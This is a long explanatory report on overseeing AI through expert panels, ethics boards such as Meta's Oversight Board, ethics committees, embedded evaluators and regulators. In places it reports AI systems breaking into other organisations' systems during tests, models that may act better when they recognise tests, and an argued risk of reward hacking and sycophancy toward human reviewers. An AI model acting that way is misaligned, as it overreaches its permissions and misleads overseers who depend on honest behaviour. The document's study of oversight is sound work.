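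Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate why scores varied. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as reviewers in general saw it (variance 1.28), the reviewer's usual strictness (0.24) and the reviewer's particular opinion of that paper (1.27). Strictness accounted for the least variation, as in HealthBench. After the organisers corrected for it, about half of the remaining variation came from individual reviewers' opinions that the others didn't share.

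These figures can also be used to test the averaging formula. If three reviewers' opinions were independent, averaging them would cut the last variance from 1.27 to 0.42, and the correlation between two committees' averages should be 1.28 ÷ (1.28 + 0.42), or about 0.75. The observed correlation in 2014 was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence describe this as consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, which is the model's figure for two single reviewers. Averaging seems to have helped the committees much less than it would have if their members had judged independently. Reviewers on one committee may have influenced each other, or the model may be too simple.

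Noise also affected which papers went to an ethics reviewer. In 2021, one set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers for ethical concerns and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. An organisation that relies on staff to notice and escalate ethical problems could have the same trouble, even if its ethics board is consistent.

### Do procedures help?

For complex judgments, Kahneman recommends what he calls *decision hygiene*. A reviewer breaks the decision into parts, judges each part on the facts and independently of the others, and forms an overall view only at the end. For simple judgments, a short rule may be enough. His example is the Apgar score, a checklist for the health of newborn babies, which he thinks removes nearly all the noise between doctors.

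Breaking a judgment into parts has helped automated graders match experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) replaced broad principles for assessing AI health advice with a tree of yes-or-no criteria. The automated grader's agreement with a panel of six experts rose from 0.291 to 0.876, where 1 is perfect agreement. But these scores do not measure how well the experts agree with each other. The physicians in HealthBench also answered yes-or-no questions about written criteria, and they still disagreed on more than a fifth of them.

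Better information may reduce noise more than better wording. In a separate exercise, physicians sorted many of the HealthBench questions by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders split in 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.4% when the question was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. An organisation might therefore reduce noise by giving its reviewers the full case file, although ambiguous or incomplete questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

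Criminal sentencing comes closest to a before-and-after test. American judges used to give very different sentences for similar crimes, until federal guidelines from 1984 limited their choice. In 2005 the guidelines became advisory. According to Kahneman, noise then returned to roughly its earlier level, and the judges were happier. This suggests that binding rules reduced noise while they lasted, and that professionals may resist them. It does not show whether the more uniform sentences were fairer.

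These studies show that experts disagree, and the mathematics shows when a panel should help. But none of the studies measured noise before and after an organisation introduced oversight roles for an AI system, so they don't test whether such roles reduce noise in practice. A good test wouldn't be hard to design. Several hospitals could run the same noise audit, half could then introduce second readers or a review panel, and all could repeat the audit with new cases. The researchers would need to know the correct answers to tell whether the reviewers had become more accurate or had only learned to make the same mistakes.

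### When disagreement shouldn't be averaged away

The error equation requires a true value to measure judgments against. A prediction that a loan applicant will default can be checked against what happens, but there is no true value for whether a chatbot should joke about religion. Kahneman defines noise as *unwanted* variability, which leaves open whose disagreement an organisation should want to remove.

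Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to decide. He writes about annotators, the people whose ratings of AI answers developers use to train models, and asks why anyone should take their judgments into account. He distinguishes three reasons. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgment to more cases, provide evidence about something, or have authority to decide because they represent the public. Evidence can be about a fact or about what a community thinks, and these call for different treatment:

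| Role of the judgment | Whom to choose | What disagreement means | How to combine judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the organisation would | Mostly error | Majority vote, which the organisation may overrule |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Mostly error | Majority vote can be enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group | Real differences in the community | Report the share on each side |
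| Authority | A random or representative group | Real differences between people with a right to be heard | Whatever rule is fair, which needs a moral argument |

Coyne doesn't discuss oversight roles, but his distinctions apply well to them. A loan officer who checks whether an AI followed the bank's lending policy is extending the bank's judgment. A radiologist who looks for a bleed gives evidence about a fact, so a hospital has good reason to average her opinion with others. A works council that objects to software for monitoring staff is speaking for the employees, not estimating a fact, so averaging its objection with the views of four managers would defeat the purpose of consulting it.

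Suppose ten reviewers decide whether a chatbot may repeat a slur from a song. Seven say yes, and the three who belong to the group the slur insults say no. A majority vote records the answer as acceptable, and if the panel splits the same way on a thousand similar questions, the three lose every time. Coyne calls this *majoritarian collapse*. Reporting that 30% objected would preserve the disagreement, but someone still has to decide what the chatbot does. If all ten have a right to take part in that decision, a majority vote isn't obviously the fair way to make it.

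Organisations can also mix the models in ways that don't work. OpenAI's researchers said that an early version of their training method aligned the model with their own preferences, and they tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Such screening is sensible for extension, but it would ruin a panel meant to represent the public. Coyne is most worried about developers who claim to defer to independent judges while keeping control, because they appear to hand over responsibility they still hold. A company that chose ethics board members for agreeing with it would raise the same concern.

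High agreement can be a sign that a procedure has gone wrong. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell the story of researchers whose rules for classifying violence on television were so strict that raters agreed very well. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, an action series about crime. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would be perfectly consistent but wrong. They add that if some errors are inevitable, a little variation may at least prevent the same kind of paper from losing every time.

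As Kraus and Kroll emphasise, disagreement about values can still contain noise, because people misread instructions and get tired whatever the subject. Giving reviewers some cases twice would help to distinguish noise from real disagreement. If a reviewer objects to an answer in March and accepts it in May without being able to say what changed, her first vote was probably noise. If she objects both times, and others with similar experience also object, the organisation has found a real difference of opinion, and adding reviewers won't remove it.

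## What ethics boards decide, and whether their decisions carry over to new cases

Averaging people's answers doesn't settle what an AI system may do when they disagree about values, so companies and universities often leave such questions to an ethics board. A board has time for only a few cases, so it can keep up with a growing number only if other people or software apply its rulings to the rest. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, has an unusually detailed public record. Its rulings affect other cases mainly when Meta rewrites a rule or changes its software, which Meta can usually refuse to do.

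### What boards receive and issue

A research ethics committee receives a plan before the work starts. A release committee receives a finished model that the company wants to publish. Meta's Oversight Board mostly receives disputes about posts that moderators or automated systems have already removed or left up.

Boards can respond in several ways:

- *Advice* leaves the decision with whoever asked. In November 2025 Meta asked the Board about expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, beyond the United States. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Board set out criteria for excluding countries or delaying a launch, for instance during armed conflict, but didn't tell Meta to stop.
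- A *binding ruling* settles one case. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake because it contained hate speech against refugees.
- A *general rule* covers a class of cases. A board might rule, for example, that the company must release a small version of each model and look for misuse before it releases a larger one.
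- A *veto* stops a project or release until the board is satisfied.

An ethics board relies on other people to carry out its decisions. Moderators remove posts, engineers change software, and executives delay launches. Even a veto works only if the release team can't publish without the board's approval.

### Five design choices

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company faces when designing one. The paper is for developers of the most advanced AI and focuses mainly on preventing severe harm to large numbers of people.

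**Responsibilities.** A board could advise the company's directors, oversee releases and publications, help assess risks, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethical principles, or receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett and colleagues think one of the most important times to intervene is when the company decides whether to release a model or publish research. They also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. A board that only has time for a quick check could then make the company less safe.

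An external board is a separate legal entity with a contract, so it can be more independent and its decisions can bind the company. An internal board is made up of employees, who can get information more easily, but management can overrule or disband the board. Meta's board is external. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a company that contracts the board members.

The company has to decide who picks the board's members, how long they serve and who can remove them. Schuett and colleagues think a board should choose its own future members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member for how they voted. How often the board meets also matters. Axon, a maker of Tasers and police body cameras, held two official meetings of its ethics board a year, with other contact in between. That may be enough to set a policy, but it is hardly enough to examine a model that changes every few weeks.

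A high voting threshold can bias a board towards inaction, and whether inaction is cautious depends on what happens if the board doesn't act. Suppose a ten-member board needs seven votes to act. Four objectors can block the release of a model if the company needs the board's approval, but even six can't stop it if the company may go ahead unless the board objects.

A board needs money, information and sometimes outside experts. Management's reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to compare several sources. They also prefer indirect funding, because a company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage.

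These recommendations come from reasoning and a few cases. Schuett and colleagues didn't measure which designs reduce harm, and they think most design choices depend on the company.

### How a ruling is supposed to spread

Precedent saves courts work because lower courts have to follow the rulings of higher ones. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) borrowed part of this idea for the Board, which decides cases in panels that should generally defer to its past decisions. The Board can also ask the company to apply a ruling to other copies of the same content. Meta now promises to do this for "identical content with parallel context" where technically and operationally possible. The context matters because one person may share a violent image to praise the violence and another to condemn it.

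Meta has no lower courts to apply the Oversight Board's reasoning to new cases. Its moderators and software handle billions of posts under Meta's own rules, so the Board's reasoning affects a similar but not identical post only if Meta writes it into those rules or the new post also reaches the Board. The Board therefore attaches recommendations to many of its rulings. Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days but can reject them.

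### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

According to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), the Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, a third more than the year before. It issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Social Media Today reported that it issued 53 in 2023.

Of the 65 decisions, 32 were full reviews, two were urgent reviews and 31 were summary decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that summary decisions cover cases in which Meta reverses its decision on a post after the Board selects it for review. Meta had therefore conceded before the Board ruled in nearly half of the decisions. This suggests that the prospect of outside review makes the company reconsider, but it also means that Meta had made mistakes it could recognise on a second look.

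The Oversight Board overturned Meta's decisions in four of its first five rulings, according to Access Now's *Facebook Oversight Board Makes First Decisions, But System Remains Flawed*. The Board picks a few cases that raise difficult or important questions, so a high share of reversals doesn't show that most of Meta's decisions are wrong.

Appeals Centre Europe, by contrast, decides individual disputes between users and platforms. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and more than half were eligible. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. These are also selected cases, but a user with an eligible dispute has a much better chance of getting an answer about her own post. The drawback is that the Centre's workload grows with demand, and it received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

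The Oversight Board avoids most of that growth by leaving nearly all appeals undecided. Its claim to handle volume therefore depends on whether Meta carries out its recommendations. The Board tracks this itself and asks Meta for proof. Its status table of August 2025 can be condensed as follows:

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information shows Meta carried it out in full | 60 |
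| Published information shows Meta carried it out in part | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta says it has done it, or already did it, without publishing proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta left out or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

The table's rows add up to 315 recommendations, although the Oversight Board counts 317. Published information shows that Meta has fully or partly implemented 107 of them, or about a third. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years, says Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations. The table doesn't support that figure, which appears to include unfinished work and Meta's own unproven claims.

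Meta's figures are even more favorable. The company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that it had committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of recommendations, though exploring a change commits the company to very little.

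A third is still a substantial share, given that Meta was free to reject the recommendations. In response to the Board, the company began to label AI-generated content and to tell users which rule it thinks they have broken. Meta might have made some of these changes anyway, and a small wording change counts the same as a major reform in these figures.

### From one post to similar posts

Decisions carry over most easily to exact copies. When a moderator finds that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a bank, and software then removes the image wherever it reappears. This also spreads mistakes. Moderators wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, and the software removed it when other people posted it. The Oversight Board told Meta to reassess images in the bank when users often win appeals against their removal, and Meta built a tool that detects sudden spikes in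 wrongly matched content. Correcting one entry can protect thousands of posts because software can tell fairly well whether two images are the same.

Decisions are harder to apply to other posts that use the same words, because the meaning of the words varies. Meta used to remove Iranian protest posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which can mean "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". After the Board argued that protesters were using it as political rhetoric, Meta allowed it in that context. The number of Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts. In a separate opinion, the Board objected to Meta's treatment of "shaheed", an Arabic word loosely translated as "martyr", which had led to more removals than any other word. After Meta changed that policy, the number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%.

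These figures suggest that the new rules affected many posts the Board never saw. But they compare periods before and after a change, with no comparison group, and political events also affect how often people write about Khamenei or martyrs. An increase also doesn't show that Meta now removes the right posts. The Board could learn more by taking a random sample of posts covered by a ruling and checking how many Meta handled correctly.

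A series of sexual harassment cases tests more directly whether the Board's decisions carry over. In 2022 the Board considered a video of a sexual assault in India and asked Meta to create an exception for posts that raise awareness of such abuse. Meta did so, and in the three months from December 2024 it identified more than 15,000 pieces of content that met the new criteria, including some it would previously have removed.

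In November 2025 an Indian news organisation posted a video of a woman on a bus confronting a man who had allegedly tried to grope her. Meta removed it under the same policy the Oversight Board had asked it to soften. Meta also removed a Brazilian video of a man holding his clothed genitals beside a woman on a bus. The Board found both removals wrong, according to NDTV Profit's *Fix 'Creepshot' Guidelines For Advocacy, Oversight Board Tells Meta*, and Meta restored the videos with warning screens.

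The way Meta wrote the exception may explain why it didn't protect these posts. It covered unwanted sexual touching but no other forms of sexual violence, and Meta applied it only to cases that staff had escalated to specialists, so an ordinary moderator couldn't use it even for a post that qualified. The 2022 ruling carried over to thousands of posts, but not to two that most people would probably see as the same kind of case. The Board has now asked Meta to widen the exception.

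Sometimes it is not yet clear whether a ruling will apply to other cases. In 2026 Meta's Oversight Board reviewed an account ban for the first time. It upheld the ban but criticised Meta's process as opaque and inconsistent. Punto Informatico's *L'Oversight Board di Meta critica i ban e chiede più trasparenza* noted that it was unclear whether other users would benefit, because Meta had called the case a pilot.

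General rules also need checking after the company adopts them. Meta confirmed in June 2025 that it had built the elections framework the Oversight Board had requested in 2023. Even so, Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil prompted the Oversight Board (2026) to publish a statement on election integrity in October 2026.

### Research ethics committees

Research ethics committees have a simpler way to make people listen, because they review a study before it begins and researchers who need approval can't start without it. Most concentrate on risks to the people taking part. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review also considers harm to society, and makes ethical reflection a condition of research funding. The researchers need the money and can still alter their plans, so the review doesn't have to persuade a reluctant company to change a finished product.

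In *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, Drukarch and Viktorova recommend something similar for companies. Review would begin when a team has an idea or plans to buy a system, and the outcome would affect the project's approval, budget and timetable. An early review can't anticipate everything, so they also want committees to reassess projects whose scope or design changes.

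Committees reviewing the same work don't always agree. Investigators who run one medical study at several hospitals have long complained that committees ask for different changes to the same protocol, the document that describes the study. In the NeurIPS experiment, too, the two sets of committees mostly flagged different papers for ethical concerns. Written precedents might make committees more consistent, but only if committees share their reasons with each other.

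AI could make the problem harder to see. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, an article in *Ethics & Human Research*, considers committees that let a language model sort protocols while human reviewers check its work. The model can't observe whether a study respects its participants, so it relies on *proxies*, observable features that stand in for ethical principles. For example, it might treat a detailed consent form as a sign of respect, but a study with an excellent form could still recruit people who feel unable to refuse.

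The human reviewer is supposed to notice the difference, but the article argues that her involvement creates new ways to fail. She may rely on a reassuring detail that the model invented. If developers use her approvals to improve the model, it may learn to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose (*reward hacking*) or to tell her what she seems to want to hear (*sycophancy*). The suggested remedies include tying the model's claims to retrieved documents, using structured prompts, running calibration drills for reviewers and having AI systems argue against each other.

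This claim rests on argument rather than on measurements of what happens in committees. It fits Shi and colleagues' finding that, on questions the AI got wrong, raters did worse with its suggestions than without them. A committee could test for the problem by sending a random sample of low-risk protocols to full review without showing members the model's classifications.

### What happened to boards with different powers

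Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in 2019, with eight members and plans for four meetings a year. Employees petitioned against two controversial appointees, one member resigned in protest, and Google closed the council about a week after announcing it. Drukarch and Viktorova blame both the way Google chose members and the council's lack of authority. The choice of members has better support as an explanation, because the council closed before anyone could see whether Google would take its advice.

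Axon's ethics board worked for three years. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon then paused the project. The public resignations may have persuaded Axon to pause when advice alone couldn't, but members who have resigned can't apply that pressure again. Axon later set up a new council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

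| Board | Formal power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advisory council | Advice | Google closed it within about a week |
| Axon's ethics board | Advice | Axon bypassed it on drones, and most members resigned |
| DeepMind's review committee | Internal review | It played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding rulings on posts, advice on rules | Meta restored or removed the posts and adopted some of the advice |

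OpenAI and Anthropic gave their oversight bodies powers more closely tied to model releases. In 2024 OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee, made up of members of its board of directors, could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has less direct power. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose some of the company's directors, who can influence management.

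OpenAI's committee can act more directly than Anthropic's trustees, but its members are also directors of the company they oversee. The trustees are further from the business, but they may have to work through the directors they chose if they object to a release. If either company delays or cancels a release in 2026, management may have reached that decision alone. A published decision, minutes or a reliable account would have to show that the committee or the trustees contributed before the delay or cancellation could count as evidence that their oversight works.

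### Are ethics boards just for show?

*Ethics washing* means using ethical principles or institutions mainly for public relations. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, an article in a Harvard law journal, accuses the Board of a version of this. The Board's decisions look like court rulings, but the article argues that they technically bind no one and have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do.

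Schuett and colleagues do count the Board's rulings as binding, because a company can commit itself by contract. But they accept that a board can't force a company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of refusing is liability for breach of contract. The two accounts therefore differ less than they seem to, and Meta, which gave the Board its power voluntarily, can let that power lapse.

Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that in 2026 Meta considered abandoning the Board before committing another $13 million. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reports that the Board didn't disclose the amount. Meta can't take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, because the money goes into an irrevocable trust. But members who want the Board to survive know that Meta can decline to renew the funding.

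Defenders can reply that the Board has changed practices in which Meta had an interest. One was *cross-check*, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Harmful posts could stay up for days or months while they awaited review. After a whistleblower exposed the programme, the Board investigated and made 32 recommendations, and Meta admitted to "a lack of governance". Meta later reported that for 90% of the tasks created in the review queues in the first half of 2023, resolution time was 96% shorter than in the previous six months. The whistleblower deserves some of the credit, and the figures are Meta's own, but a board that existed only for show would have been unlikely to press the company on how it treated its most powerful users.

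This reply is convincing for matters the Board gets to examine, but not when the company keeps a decision from the Board or asks only a convenient part of the question. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the end of third-party fact-checking in the United States more than a year before the Board gave its opinion on Community Notes, and Meta had asked only about expanding Community Notes to other countries.

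A handful of boards is too few to prove which features matter, but the cases suggest that timing matters at least as much as formal power. Axon's board learned about an announcement too late to influence it, whereas researchers who need Stanford's funding have to go through the review before they get it. Boards also seem to do better when they can choose some of their own cases, see internal data and publish their reasons, and when the company has to respond. The Oversight Board has most of these advantages, although it admits it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

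A board's legal force alone doesn't determine how much effect it has. DeepMind's committee was internal, yet it helped shape an important release. Meta's Board can order the company to restore one post, but its effect on thousands of similar posts comes mostly from recommendations that Meta may refuse. A company that gave a board binding power over similar cases would have to let outsiders write some of its rules, and Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to resist that.

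## How auditors, regulators and other outside representatives oversee AI

An ethics board usually gets its powers from the company it oversees, and the company can let those powers lapse. Institutional representatives answer to someone other than the company. A regulator acts for the state, a works council for employees, and an auditor, at least in principle, for anyone who relies on the audit. They can publish a finding the company dislikes without risking a promotion, and they can compare the company with its competitors. Some can make a company hand over documents or stop selling a product.

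To have influence, auditors, regulators and other outside representatives need a *mandate*, meaning a defined question and the right to ask it, and *access* to the evidence. They also need enough time and skill for an *investigation* and the freedom to *report* what they find, and bad findings must have a *consequence*. Evaluators of the most advanced AI have gained access and freedom to publish since 2025, but most still can't make a company do anything.

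### What an outside reader can notice

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the argument using some unpublished material. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before it could do all of it.

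METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model. An employee might have found the same faults, but would have had more trouble saying publicly that her employer was right for inadequate reasons. These faults matter because Anthropic may use the same kind of survey to defend a more capable model, when the conclusion could be wrong.

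METR's *Featured Research* lists at least six such inquiries between October 2025 and August 2026. One, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. None of the companies would normally give a competitor's staff this access, so only an outsider could have compared the four.

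### Where the chain breaks

An outside overseer's mandate can be too narrow to cover a danger. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to embed its staff in AI companies, so it would benefit if companies accepted the argument. The argument is still sound, since a test can't prevent something that happens before the test begins.

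Evaluators can get access to a model too late to make much use of it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' capabilities in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days before its release. It cut back the assessment to fit that schedule but then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 days.

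Investigators with access can also have more material than they can read. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had much worse judgment than human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as complaining that the agents' outputs often left out important details or were wrong. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.) The investigators therefore ran a risk similar to that of the radiologists who missed cancers the AI hadn't marked. They knew the summaries were unreliable, but they couldn't tell from that what a particular summary had left out.

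More time wouldn't solve every problem, because models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it's very hard to make test results informative about how models behave in other settings. But he thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

Anthropic's redactions show how reporting by outside assessors can fail. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the increase was due to AI itself. The assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in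 October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a serious reason, since publishing those details could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But the redactions also keep readers from judging the hidden evidence for themselves, which matters a lot because much of it had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team disagreed about some of it. METR did publish a table describing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where they have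 to trust METR.

The terms for publishing outside assessments used to be stricter. Contract extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything. Under METR's newer agreement with Anthropic, the company can demand narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can challenge the redactions in public.

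Even a full and critical report may change nothing. In May 2026 the White House was considering a government review of new models that wouldn't necessarily block their release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that review without consequence isn't meaningful oversight. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also works through voluntary agreements with developers. England's exams regulator had an outside advisory group in 2020, but the group couldn't stop the grading algorithm.

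Public authorities can use legal powers that no evaluator has. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are allegations for a court to decide. A court can order a company to produce evidence and change its conduct, but it usually acts after the harm has occurred.

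### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Both companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

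Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

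Accenture also has a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025, and helps promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A damaging report on Claude could make it harder for Accenture to sell Claude to its clients. Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI may well be an advantage, as Anthropic says, but a firm without a sales partnership could hire people with similar knowledge.

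The arrangement with METR has fewer commercial ties. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

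On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of AI models. The terms of three of the arrangements at the two companies show how much "embedded" can vary:

| Evaluator | Question | Staff and time | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
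| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine human control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Redactions, and special rules for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | Redactions, and no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI acknowledged that this would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like a contractor than an auditor. He welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

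Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the group's access to OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and has agreed to plan a broader assessment for early 2027. It will also send its full findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which could delay a release but doesn't have to act on the findings.

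Assessors' conversations with employees have become the main point of dispute. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation, which may deter employees who have something awkward to report.

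Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if Apollo has no other proof. Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, so refusing would be at least slightly embarrassing for OpenAI.

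The dispute intensified after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety, all of whom later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI told critics of the programme that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

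OpenAI's reply is about the programme and doesn't explain the dismissals, and the three former employees' worries don't show that support for outside evaluation was the reason for them. Whatever the reason, the investigators' main technical contact no longer works there, and an outsider with six weeks depends heavily on insiders who know where to look.

### Who appoints, who pays and who can compel

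Under the EU AI Act, providers can't sell some AI systems without a certificate from a *notified body*, a testing organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. The body can later suspend or withdraw the certificate. But the provider usually chooses the notified body and pays its fees.

Providers of many high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, assess their own compliance without a notified body. Some biometric systems need an outside assessment, and the head-scan software in the hospital example would normally need one too, because it is a medical device. According to NPR, the Act recommends but doesn't require outside evaluators for the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

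California has begun by regulating AI evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should require embedded evaluators at the most advanced AI companies, and what should count as an adequate audit.

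President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It contains a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and a company that ignored it would break no law, but it may have had some influence, since OpenAI cited it as a reason for its November programme.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the outsider | Who pays | Power over the company |
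|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | Usually the provider, from an approved list | Provider | Can refuse or withdraw a required certificate |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The company, by contract | Usually the company | The laws mainly set rules for evaluators |
| White House accord | The company | The company, or the evaluator's donors | None |
| Regulator or state prosecutor | The state | Taxpayers | Can demand evidence and seek penalties |

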